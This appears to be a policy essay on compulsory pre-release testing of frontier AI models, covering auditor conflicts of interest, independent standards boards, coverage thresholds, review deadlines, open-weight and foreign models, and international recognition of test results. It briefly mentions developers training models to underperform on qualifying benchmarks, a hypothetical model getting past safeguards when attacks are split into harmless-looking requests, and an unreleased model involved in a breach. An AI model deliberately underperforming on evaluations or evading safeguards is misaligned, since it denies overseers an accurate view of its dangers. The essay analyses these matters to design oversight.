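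Meanwhile, regulators made ratings hard to do without. In 1936 federal officials barred banks from buying speculative bonds, which they identified partly from the agencies' manuals. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies had rated highly. Rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds came to use ratings too. No general law made a company get a rating, but many large investors could not buy its bonds without one. By the start of 2003, after several mergers, the SEC recognised only three agencies.

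The conflict of interest was worst for securities made from mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer were repaid first, so they accepted a lower interest rate. The bank therefore paid less interest if an agency gave the highest rating to a larger part of the pool.

Suppose a bank had a $1 billion pool. One agency would give its top rating to 80 per cent of the pool and a stricter one to 75 per cent. If investors accepted 5 per cent interest on top-rated securities and demanded 7 per cent on the rest, the lenient agency's extra $50 million of top ratings would save the bank $1 million a year. The bank could ask both agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the lenient one. The stricter agency would lose the fee, and probably later ones, because a few banks arranged many of the deals.

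The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had given that rating in 2006.

Fees do not explain all of these mistakes. The agencies' calculations also relied on data from decades when house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. But an agency that noticed this problem and became stricter on its own would have lost business to the others.

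### What reform changed

In 2006 Congress made it easier for new credit rating agencies to gain recognition. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine every recognised agency each year. Agencies must keep sales staff from influencing ratings. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose debt they helped to rate, the agency must check whether the prospect of the job affected the rating.

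Issuers still choose and pay most of their credit rating agencies. Dodd-Frank also had the SEC study a system in which an independent board would assign agencies to deals. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system. Anthropic has suggested that the government assign AI evaluators at random, which would address the same conflict of interest.

Ratings also still matter in insurance. Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* reported that American insurers held $512 billion of bonds with private ratings, which the agencies do not publish. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that these bonds were, on average, about three grades riskier than bonds with the same public rating. One agency, Egan-Jones, issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one per analyst every two working days. Its founder, Sean Egan,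 says investment in technology explains the pace, and he questions his larger rivals' accuracy.

Congress responded to the ratings failure partly by taking ratings out of federal rules. Making an AI test compulsory would instead give the tester's judgment more legal force. Congress should therefore settle who chooses and pays the tester before requiring developers to pass.

The White House Accord lets companies choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defended this freedom, arguing that it avoids the usual problems of government licensing and still brings in a specialised outside auditor. It also noted that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise. That threat could help if a company hired no auditor, but a company that hired a lenient one might not have broken its promise.

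### Separating the standards from the companies

The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations would divide the work among institutions. AI companies could not fund specification, which means defining "safe" and "tested". Industry would instead fund shared infrastructure, such as testing software, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. For example, the research organisation RAND might contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

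Under this division, a developer could pay for better testing equipment without gaining a say over the pass mark. But specification would need neutral funding, which would come to $35 million a year in the budget above if it included writing the tests. A levy required by law would technically come from industry, but it would address most of the concern if companies could neither withhold the money nor direct its use.

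Gadinis proposes that an independent board write a standard for AI companies and that auditors check whether the companies follow it. He doubts that a company's own structure can restrain it. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be a check on its chief executive, but in his words it "dissolved on contact with him". He modelled his plan on the international accounting standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

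An American agency could refuse to rely on certificates from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI until Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer controlled it. The SEC once put similar pressure on the accountants. Independent standards would not be enough, however. An independent board set American accounting standards when Enron collapsed, but Enron still chose and paid its auditor.

### Who sits on the board

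Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members and with winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Thomas thinks judgment, political skill and experience of challenging management matter more, because the staff would write the tests while the board would approve rules and settle disputes. Thomas is probably right about most of the seats, but the board would need a few members who could tell when the staff or the companies were wrong on technical questions.

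FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If everyone votes, the industry governors need only two public governors' votes for a majority. The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations described a related problem, "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public representatives move a board away from the public's priorities. For example, a former academic who begins advising an AI investor may still formally count as independent. The body should check its directors' interests every year, not only when they join.

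Thomas would have members elect the industry governors, because a seat for every company would make the board too large. A new independent governor would need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the independent ones. This would keep out candidates the industry did not respect, but also let six of ten industry governors block someone for being too strict. A fairer rule might let the industry governors object once and then leave the choice to the independent governors.

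The President can now dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies, so Thomas would let only the board remove its own members. That would protect them from political pressure but increase the constitutional risk, since courts have been more willing to uphold private bodies that an agency firmly controls. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency remove directors for any reason, even under pressure from the President, as long as it first publishes the reason and waits 30 days.

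### Whether only industry can supply the expertise

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies could play a narrow role in AI but could not replace public oversight. Steele is a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute and a former assistant Treasury secretary for financial institutions. He accepts that AI needs more regulation but opposes rules that protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

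Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, is more hostile to self-regulation. In *Slippery slop*, she recalled that Meta began governing itself more formally around 2018, in ways that seemed designed to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. Khan wants lawmakers to consider mandatory testing and "truly independent supervision". Her account of Amodei's position omits that he has also asked for the government to have the power to block models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection.

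The industry's supporters reply that the government does not have the necessary people. An adviser to the nuclear industry's institute wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that the institute's reviews worked because the industry supplied its best experts, and that reviewers who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* claimed that nobody in government could or should work out how to regulate AI. Hassabis bases his case for industry funding on the need for computing power as well as talent.

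A private body can hire more easily than a government agency. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that industry funding would let such a body pay market wages, free of government salary limits. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency the same freedom, but he doubts that it would let civil servants earn $1 million. Borrowing engineers from the companies is harder than in the nuclear industry. According to the Los Angeles Times essay, few AI companies would part with key employees or risk losing their secrets, but enough engineers worried about safety would join a well-paid review body.

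This is a strong case for using the industry's money and former employees, but a weaker one for letting the industry control the results. A levy can fund market wages, and a law can require developers to provide computing power for the tests. City Journal's claim about government goes too far, since Britain's AI Security Institute has found serious flaws in leading models.

### The federal centre's condition

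The American testing centre, CAISI, would struggle to offer an alternative. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). At Thomas's price per engineer, the whole budget would pay for ten. Government pay is lower, so the centre can employ more people, but it must compete for them with companies that pay far more.

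In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not make the centre's findings more believable if political staff could withhold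 them.

Congress could make the centre a credible alternative by giving it a multi-year budget, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish its results. The President could probably still dismiss the director, but the vacancy and any missing reports would be easy to see. Even the full $120 million in the example would be a small federal expense.

### Signs of capture

Outsiders usually cannot watch a regulator give in to pressure, but they can look for these signs if the law requires the body to publish the records:

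| Warning sign | Records to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The body never refuses a model | Models submitted, changed and refused each year | Developers fixed the problems first |
| Danger thresholds rise as members' models improve | Dates of changes and of members' launches | New evidence showed that the old threshold was too strict |
| Staff leave to work for members | Reviewers' previous and next employers | Few other employers need their skills |
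| Results stay unpublished | Share of verdicts published, with numbers of trials and failures | Some details would help attackers |
| Non-members fail more often | Results for members and non-members | Non-members had weaker safeguards |

A lack of refusals means little without an estimate of how many to expect. If, as in the earlier example, two of 20 models were dangerous and the test was right 90 per cent of the time, a year without a failed test would happen less than once in 500 years. But if all 20 models were safe and the test wrongly failed only 1 per cent of safe ones, about four years in five would pass without a failure. Hidden positive controls would help to distinguish a lenient body from a safe industry, because the body ought to fail them.

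The score that makes a model "Frontier-class" is meant to rise, but the limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon should not rise just because every member's new model gives more help. Suppose the body allowed models to complete 40 per cent of a set of attack tasks, then raised the limit to 55 per cent three weeks before a member launched a model that completed 50 per cent. The body should have to publish its reasons for such a change, and the change should need the supervising agency's approval before it takes effect.

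Some staff will inevitably move between the body and its members, because so few people can do the work. The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations wanted stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators would not treat the job as a step toward one at a frontier company. Congress could also copy the rule for credit-rating analysts, so that if a reviewer joined a developer within a year of clearing its model, another team would re-examine the decision.

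## Running the review: coverage, deadlines, refusals and foreign models

Once passing pre-release tests becomes compulsory, even a well-funded and independent testing body needs rules for which models to examine, when to start, and what to do about a model that anyone can download from abroad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two federal proposals from early December that depend on such details. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

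### Which models the rule covers

A legislature can define coverage by what a model can do, how much computation went into training it, how much its developer spent, or how much it earned.

Hassabis would use benchmark scores, which come closest to measuring what matters. But somebody would have to run the benchmarks on a model to find out whether it needs pre-release testing, and a developer could train the model to do badly on them. The qualifying score would also rise as the field advanced. Suppose the body refuses a model in 2028 because it is too good at hacking. By 2030 a small company's model with the same hacking ability might fall below the new qualifying score and be exempt, whether or not defences had improved.

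Before training ends, a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will need, so a computing threshold gives the agency time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The U.S. House text counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) along with the original run, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two runs of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It could still avoid it by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Better methods would also make the threshold less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 2027 would take only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2030.

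The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. If those prices halved, a training run that now costs $160 million would cost $80 million and no longer be covered. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a newly launched system, which may be acceptable for a shutdown power but would defeat the purpose of a pre-release review.

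S. 5601, a Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers, uses research spending to determine coverage instead. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies with large Defense Department contracts that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. The bill counts affiliated companies' spending, so a parent company could not avoid the threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. It also covers contractors that use a model from such a developer. A spending test would still miss a laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply.

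| Threshold | How a developer could avoid it | How it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Train the model to do badly on the qualifying tests | The qualifying score rises past models that are still dangerous |
| Training computation | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Better methods need less computation |
| Cost of computation | Use the same methods to cut the size of the training run | Cloud prices fall |
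| Research spending | Work through a company that the law does not treat as an affiliate | Cheaper training lets a small laboratory catch up |
| Revenue | Give the model away | The figure describes last year's products |

These measures work better together. Developers could be required to notify the agency of any model whose training computation exceeds a threshold, and a short set of danger tests could then determine which of those models need a full review. The agency should also be able to review a model below the threshold if there is evidence that the model is dangerous. Revenue is more useful for setting a developer's fee than for deciding whether its model is safe enough to go without review.

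### When an update counts as a new model

Developers may update their products every few weeks, so they could easily avoid a rule that covered only models with a new name. The FRONTIER Act would also require a new public report after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how a developer deploys a model, such as by adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, and makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is somewhat circular, because someone has to consider the risk to decide whether it needs assessing. Commerce would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

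The bill is right to cover changes that don't alter the model's weights, because the same model can do more damage once its developer lets it send network traffic or work unattended for ten hours instead of ten minutes.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose the law requires a new review when a model's score on a set of attack tasks rises by more than five points, and a developer issues ten updates that each raise the score by two points. If the agency compares each update with the one before, none triggers a review, although the score rises by 20 points in total. The third update would trigger a review, at six points, if the agency instead compared each update with the last version that had a full review.

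Most updates should not have to wait a month. A developer could run an agreed set of automatic tests, send the results to the agency and release the update if the scores stayed within limits. The developer should release urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards. Otherwise it might have to leave a known gap in its safeguards open for 30 days while it waited for permission.

### When the clock starts

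The existing federal arrangement is a poor model for a compulsory timetable because it sets only a maximum period for government access. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. A binding rule would need a minimum waiting period as well as a deadline for the reviewers.

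The order starts the review before trusted partners receive the model. This makes sense for cyber capabilities, because a partner's employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal it. But the developer may keep changing the model while partners use it, so the public may get a different version from the one the government tested. Hassabis proposed a review just before public release, which would cover something closer to the finished product but come too late to prevent a leak from a partner.

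A statute's wording can also accidentally exempt early access for partners. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. If a testing law borrowed that definition, a developer could share a model with dozens of companies for evaluation before any review began.

Developers use their models internally before either release. A company might use a new model to write its software for months before selling the model to anyone, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved a model it had not released. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before both internal and external deployment. Hashim and colleagues considered the Act the strongest of the bills before Congress, but noted that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would require less of large developers, who would send Commerce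 a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. By then, a model might already have been in use for weeks.

Developers also produce many intermediate versions during training, and fully reviewing each one would halt research. One workable approach is to run a short set of tests when a model first acts on the company's own code or on internet-connected systems without a person approving each step. The developer could leave the full review until it is ready to give the model to partners.

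### One model's review, day by day

Suppose a developer submits a model called Alder on day 1 and hopes to launch it on day 31. The law gives reviewers 30 days and allows one 30-day extension, as the American AI Security Act would. The rest of this timetable is invented.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer submits Alder with and without its safeguards, along with its own test results and launch plan. It also supplies a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that officials can later check that the public gets the same model. |
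| 2–9 | Testers run automatic tests on both versions. |
| 10–20 | Specialists attack the safeguards and set Alder to work on a practice computer network. |
| 21 | With its safeguards on, Alder breaks into the network in 3 of 20 attempts, after testers divide the attack into harmless-looking requests. The pass mark, fixed in advance, allows no successful attempts. |
| 24 | A second team gets the same result. |
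| 25 | The agency sends the developer the finding and the transcripts in confidence. |
| 28 | The agency extends the review to day 60 and gives its reasons in writing. |
| 39 | The developer submits a new safeguard. |
| 40–50 | Testers try the attack 60 more times, with variations, and it never works. They also repeat the automatic tests in case the fix has broken something else. |
| 53 | The testers send their report to the agency. |
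| 56 | The agency approves Alder on condition that the developer watches for this kind of attack and reports any that succeed. |
| 57 | The developer may launch. |

The review has delayed the launch by 26 days, which would postpone $260 million of sales if Alder brought in $10 million a day. The attack failed in all 60 attempts, but under the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, so the developer has to keep watching for the attack.

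The timetable worked because the fix arrived on day 39. If it had arrived on day 55, the testers would have had five days for a retest that took eleven. A developer might gain by submitting a fix late if the law let it release the model once the reviewers ran out of time. The review period should therefore pause while the developer works on a fix. For Alder, the 14 days between the finding and the new safeguard would have moved the deadline from day 60 to day 74.

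### What happens when reviewers are late

The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's June blueprint would both use default approval, which lets a developer release its model if the reviewers miss their deadline. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the testing requirement would be only as binding as the federal testing centre's capacity allowed.

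Under default refusal, the model stays off the market until the agency decides. The MONITOR Act appears to work this way, since it requires approval before release. Another bill in the U.S. Senate would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and ban anyone from deploying an advanced system without meeting the programme's requirements. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

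Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one in ten is dangerous, and reviewers finish five reviews late. On average, default approval would release 0.5 dangerous models a year without a complete review, while default refusal would delay 4.5 safe ones. Default approval might compare less favourably in practice, because reviewers will probably take longest on models where they have found something worrying.

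The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how an agency can be reasonably fast under default refusal. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within about ten months and urgent ones within about six. If the FDA is late, the company still can't sell the drug, but Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, which gives the agency a strong reason to meet its targets. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

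The fee for a new drug that needs clinical data is now more than $4 million, not far below the $6 million average in the earlier budget for AI reviews. AI developers would expect a much faster answer, since a model may no longer be at the frontier after ten months.

Deadlines can weaken a review even when missing them does not release the product. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their analysis, but the risk is plausible for AI too, because a reviewer with two days left may stop looking for problems.

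Under the FDA's default approval for early trials in people, a company may generally begin 30 days after applying unless the agency stops it. This is easier to accept because a trial involves few people and doctors can halt it. An AI law could likewise allow default approval for small releases to vetted partners, since the developer can end them. Default refusal makes more sense for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. A public release through the developer's own servers falls in between. Any hold should have a final time limit after which the agency must persuade a court, because judges may treat a release as speech.

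### What the agency can decide

The agency will need more choices than yes or no:

- Pass: the developer may release the model as submitted.
- Pass with conditions: the developer may release it with specified safeguards, limits or reports.
- Staged access: only certain users, such as vetted security firms, may have it at first.
- Refusal: the developer may not release it until it has fixed the problem and passed a retest.

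Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could restrict only particular people, uses or means of access. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting the restriction and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. A refusal after a routine review should meet at least the same requirements, so that the developer knows what to fix.

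Many disputes will be about the tests. If Alder's developer thought that testers had counted a harmless action as an attack, a panel of outside specialists could rerun the attempts within ten days. A court would take longer and would still need experts. Courts are better placed to decide whether the agency broke the law or treated a rival more leniently. The model should stay off the market during the appeal unless the panel or a judge finds that the refusal was probably wrong.

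The agency also has to decide who sees which details of a review. A detailed public report on how a model helped testers build a weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one, and thieves could learn from it which company's weights to steal. The developer needs nearly all of the details to fix the problem, though it may not be cleared to see classified test tasks. The agency could give the public its decision, the kind of danger, and the numbers of trials and failures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would publish final emergency orders with redactions and explain what kind of information was withheld and why. Congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

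### Duties after release

Hassabis wanted developers to keep working with the standards body on any critical weaknesses found after release. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. If new information led a licensed assessor to conclude that its earlier favourable judgment was no longer valid, the assessor would have to tell Commerce and the developer within seven days. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response.

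If a developer cannot fix the problem, the agency may have to withdraw approval. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But that could disrupt customers, such as a hospital that built its appointment system on the model or a bank that uses it to detect fraud. The agency could limit the disruption by letting customers go back to the last approved version, and by giving them notice unless the danger was immediate.

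A withdrawal must also cover close copies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would normally apply to modified versions of a restricted model, including compressed versions and mergers with other models. They would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from giving a restricted model a little more training and selling it under another name. Enforcing an order against people who had already downloaded the weights would be much harder.

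### Where a rule can reach foreign and open-weight models

TechCentral called China the clearest gap in Hassabis's plan, because he wanted foreign models tested too but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit them.

"Access to the US market" has a fairly ordinary meaning for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer sells to American customers, and a law can allow the government to fine it or stop American companies from doing business with it. An open-weight developer may have no American customers, office or bank account, yet Americans can download the model file it posts online.

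The law could instead put the duty on the first American company that offers the model commercially. American product safety law similarly requires importers to certify that foreign-made toys meet the rules. The agency could download the weights and run the tests without the foreign developer's help. But the review would start after the weights were published, unless the developer chose to submit the model earlier.

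| Where the rule applies | What it could require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Stop offering a frontier model until it passes | People who run the model on their own machines or on a foreign cloud |
| App stores | Remove apps that use the model | Websites, and apps that do not reveal which model they use |
| Model repositories | Take down the weights | Foreign sites, direct file sharing and copies already made |
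| Business customers | Use only approved models for certain work | Private individuals and criminals |

Cloud hosts are probably the most useful of these. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which can fill the memory of a server with eight of the largest AI chips. Few people have such a server at home, so most would have to use a host, though a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent a server abroad.

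A host can easily remove a refused model from its own catalogue, but it has more trouble recognising a copy that a customer has uploaded. It could compare the file's digital fingerprint with those of refused models, but changing a single parameter produces a different fingerprint. A closer check would mean inspecting customers' private work, which many would reasonably resist.

Congress has already tried this approach with an app. The law that forced the sale of TikTok also set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing or supporting it. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025 and restored it nearly four weeks later. People who had already installed the app could still use it during that time. People who had downloaded a model's weights would be even harder to cut off, because they could run the model without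 any contact with its developer.

Some members of Congress would start with the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced in October, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. According to MeriTalk, it would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models, which an official might not notice inside another company's product. But the ban depends on a model's country of origin, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

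### The case for leaving open models alone

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), argues that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers. He is partly right, because many independent researchers can study an open model and use it to repair software. But attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Staged access could give defenders the model a few weeks before the weights became public, though it would delay access for everyone else.

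Open-weight developers have a more specific complaint about the pass mark. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so testers would have to judge it without them. Alder passed only because of a new safeguard, so an open-weight version would have failed, and perhaps no fix would have let it pass. A strict test could therefore become a ban on open models at the frontier. Lowering the standard for them would make little sense, because the public would receive the version that the testers found dangerous.

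A fairer answer is to ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do. The FRONTIER Act would not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere. This exception does not apply if the other source is an AI model of the same general kind, so a developer could not invoke it merely by pointing to a rival's model. That limit is sensible where the rival's model is behind safeguards or is itself under review, but harder to defend where the rival has already published the model's weights.

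Developers of open-weight models cannot carry out some duties after release, because they cannot monitor strangers' computers or switch off the copies running on them. The law could replace these with duties that developers can carry out, such as publishing warnings and corrected versions. The agency could also waive the fee for small groups and provide the computing for their tests.

The most practical objection to refusing a model is that Americans would lose a useful tool while foreign equivalents stayed available. The objection is strong if an equally capable foreign model is already online. But if the American model is six months ahead, a refusal could give software companies that time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. Reviewers should therefore have to estimate how long a refusal will keep the dangerous capability unavailable, and reconsider the refusal when a comparable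 model appears.

### Trade rules

A compulsory test would also affect foreign companies' trade. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows mandatory testing, but a country may not treat imported products worse than similar domestic ones or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security or human safety. Countries should normally publish a draft rule, let other members comment, and follow international standards where suitable ones exist. They must also run their tests as quickly as possible and charge foreign applicants fees comparable to those domestic applicants pay.

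A 30-day review for every frontier model would be easier to defend than one that took 30 days for American models and 90 for Chinese ones. The US government could cite security as the reason for the difference, and it has long insisted that only the United States can judge its own security needs.

It is unclear how far the WTO agreement on technical barriers covers AI. The agreement applies to products, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, whose rules on technical standards are looser and apply mainly in sectors that a country has promised to open. Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The agreement on technical barriers also excludes governments' requirements for their own purchases, so it would not cover the China FIREWALL Act.

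The right to comment on drafts could matter to countries that use frontier models but don't build them. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis's plan gives South Africa and other African countries no voice in the body that would decide which models reach them.

### Accepting one another's results

A developer facing 30-day reviews in five countries would wait 150 days if it went through them in turn. Applying to all five at once would cut the wait to 30 days, but five teams would repeat much of the same work. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages countries to accept foreign test results when they are satisfied that the results are as reliable as their own.

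A country can accept another country's test results and still make its own decision. Under a 1998 agreement, American and European laboratories can test some telecommunications equipment against each other's rules, but each side keeps its own rules. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute could report that Alder broke into the practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. An American agency that allowed no successes would refuse the model, while a country that allowed four would approve it. Neither would have to repeat the test. Classified tests would be harder to share, except among close allies.

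The Paris statement of 9 November 2026 is a small step towards countries relying on each other's tests. According to Libnanews (2026), governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control. The companies also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, and a directory alone would not oblige any country to rely on another's tests. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but said countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

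Britain wants to take the work further when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. The National reported in December that his government hoped to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and that he would outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later that month. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable international bodies in finance worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Coalition members could create such a penalty by agreeing to keep a model off their markets until one of their recognised laboratories had tested it.

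The members would first need a reason to trust those laboratories. They could send the American, British and Japanese laboratories the same set of models, some already known to be dangerous, without saying which. A laboratory that missed the dangerous ones would have to improve before other countries relied on its results.
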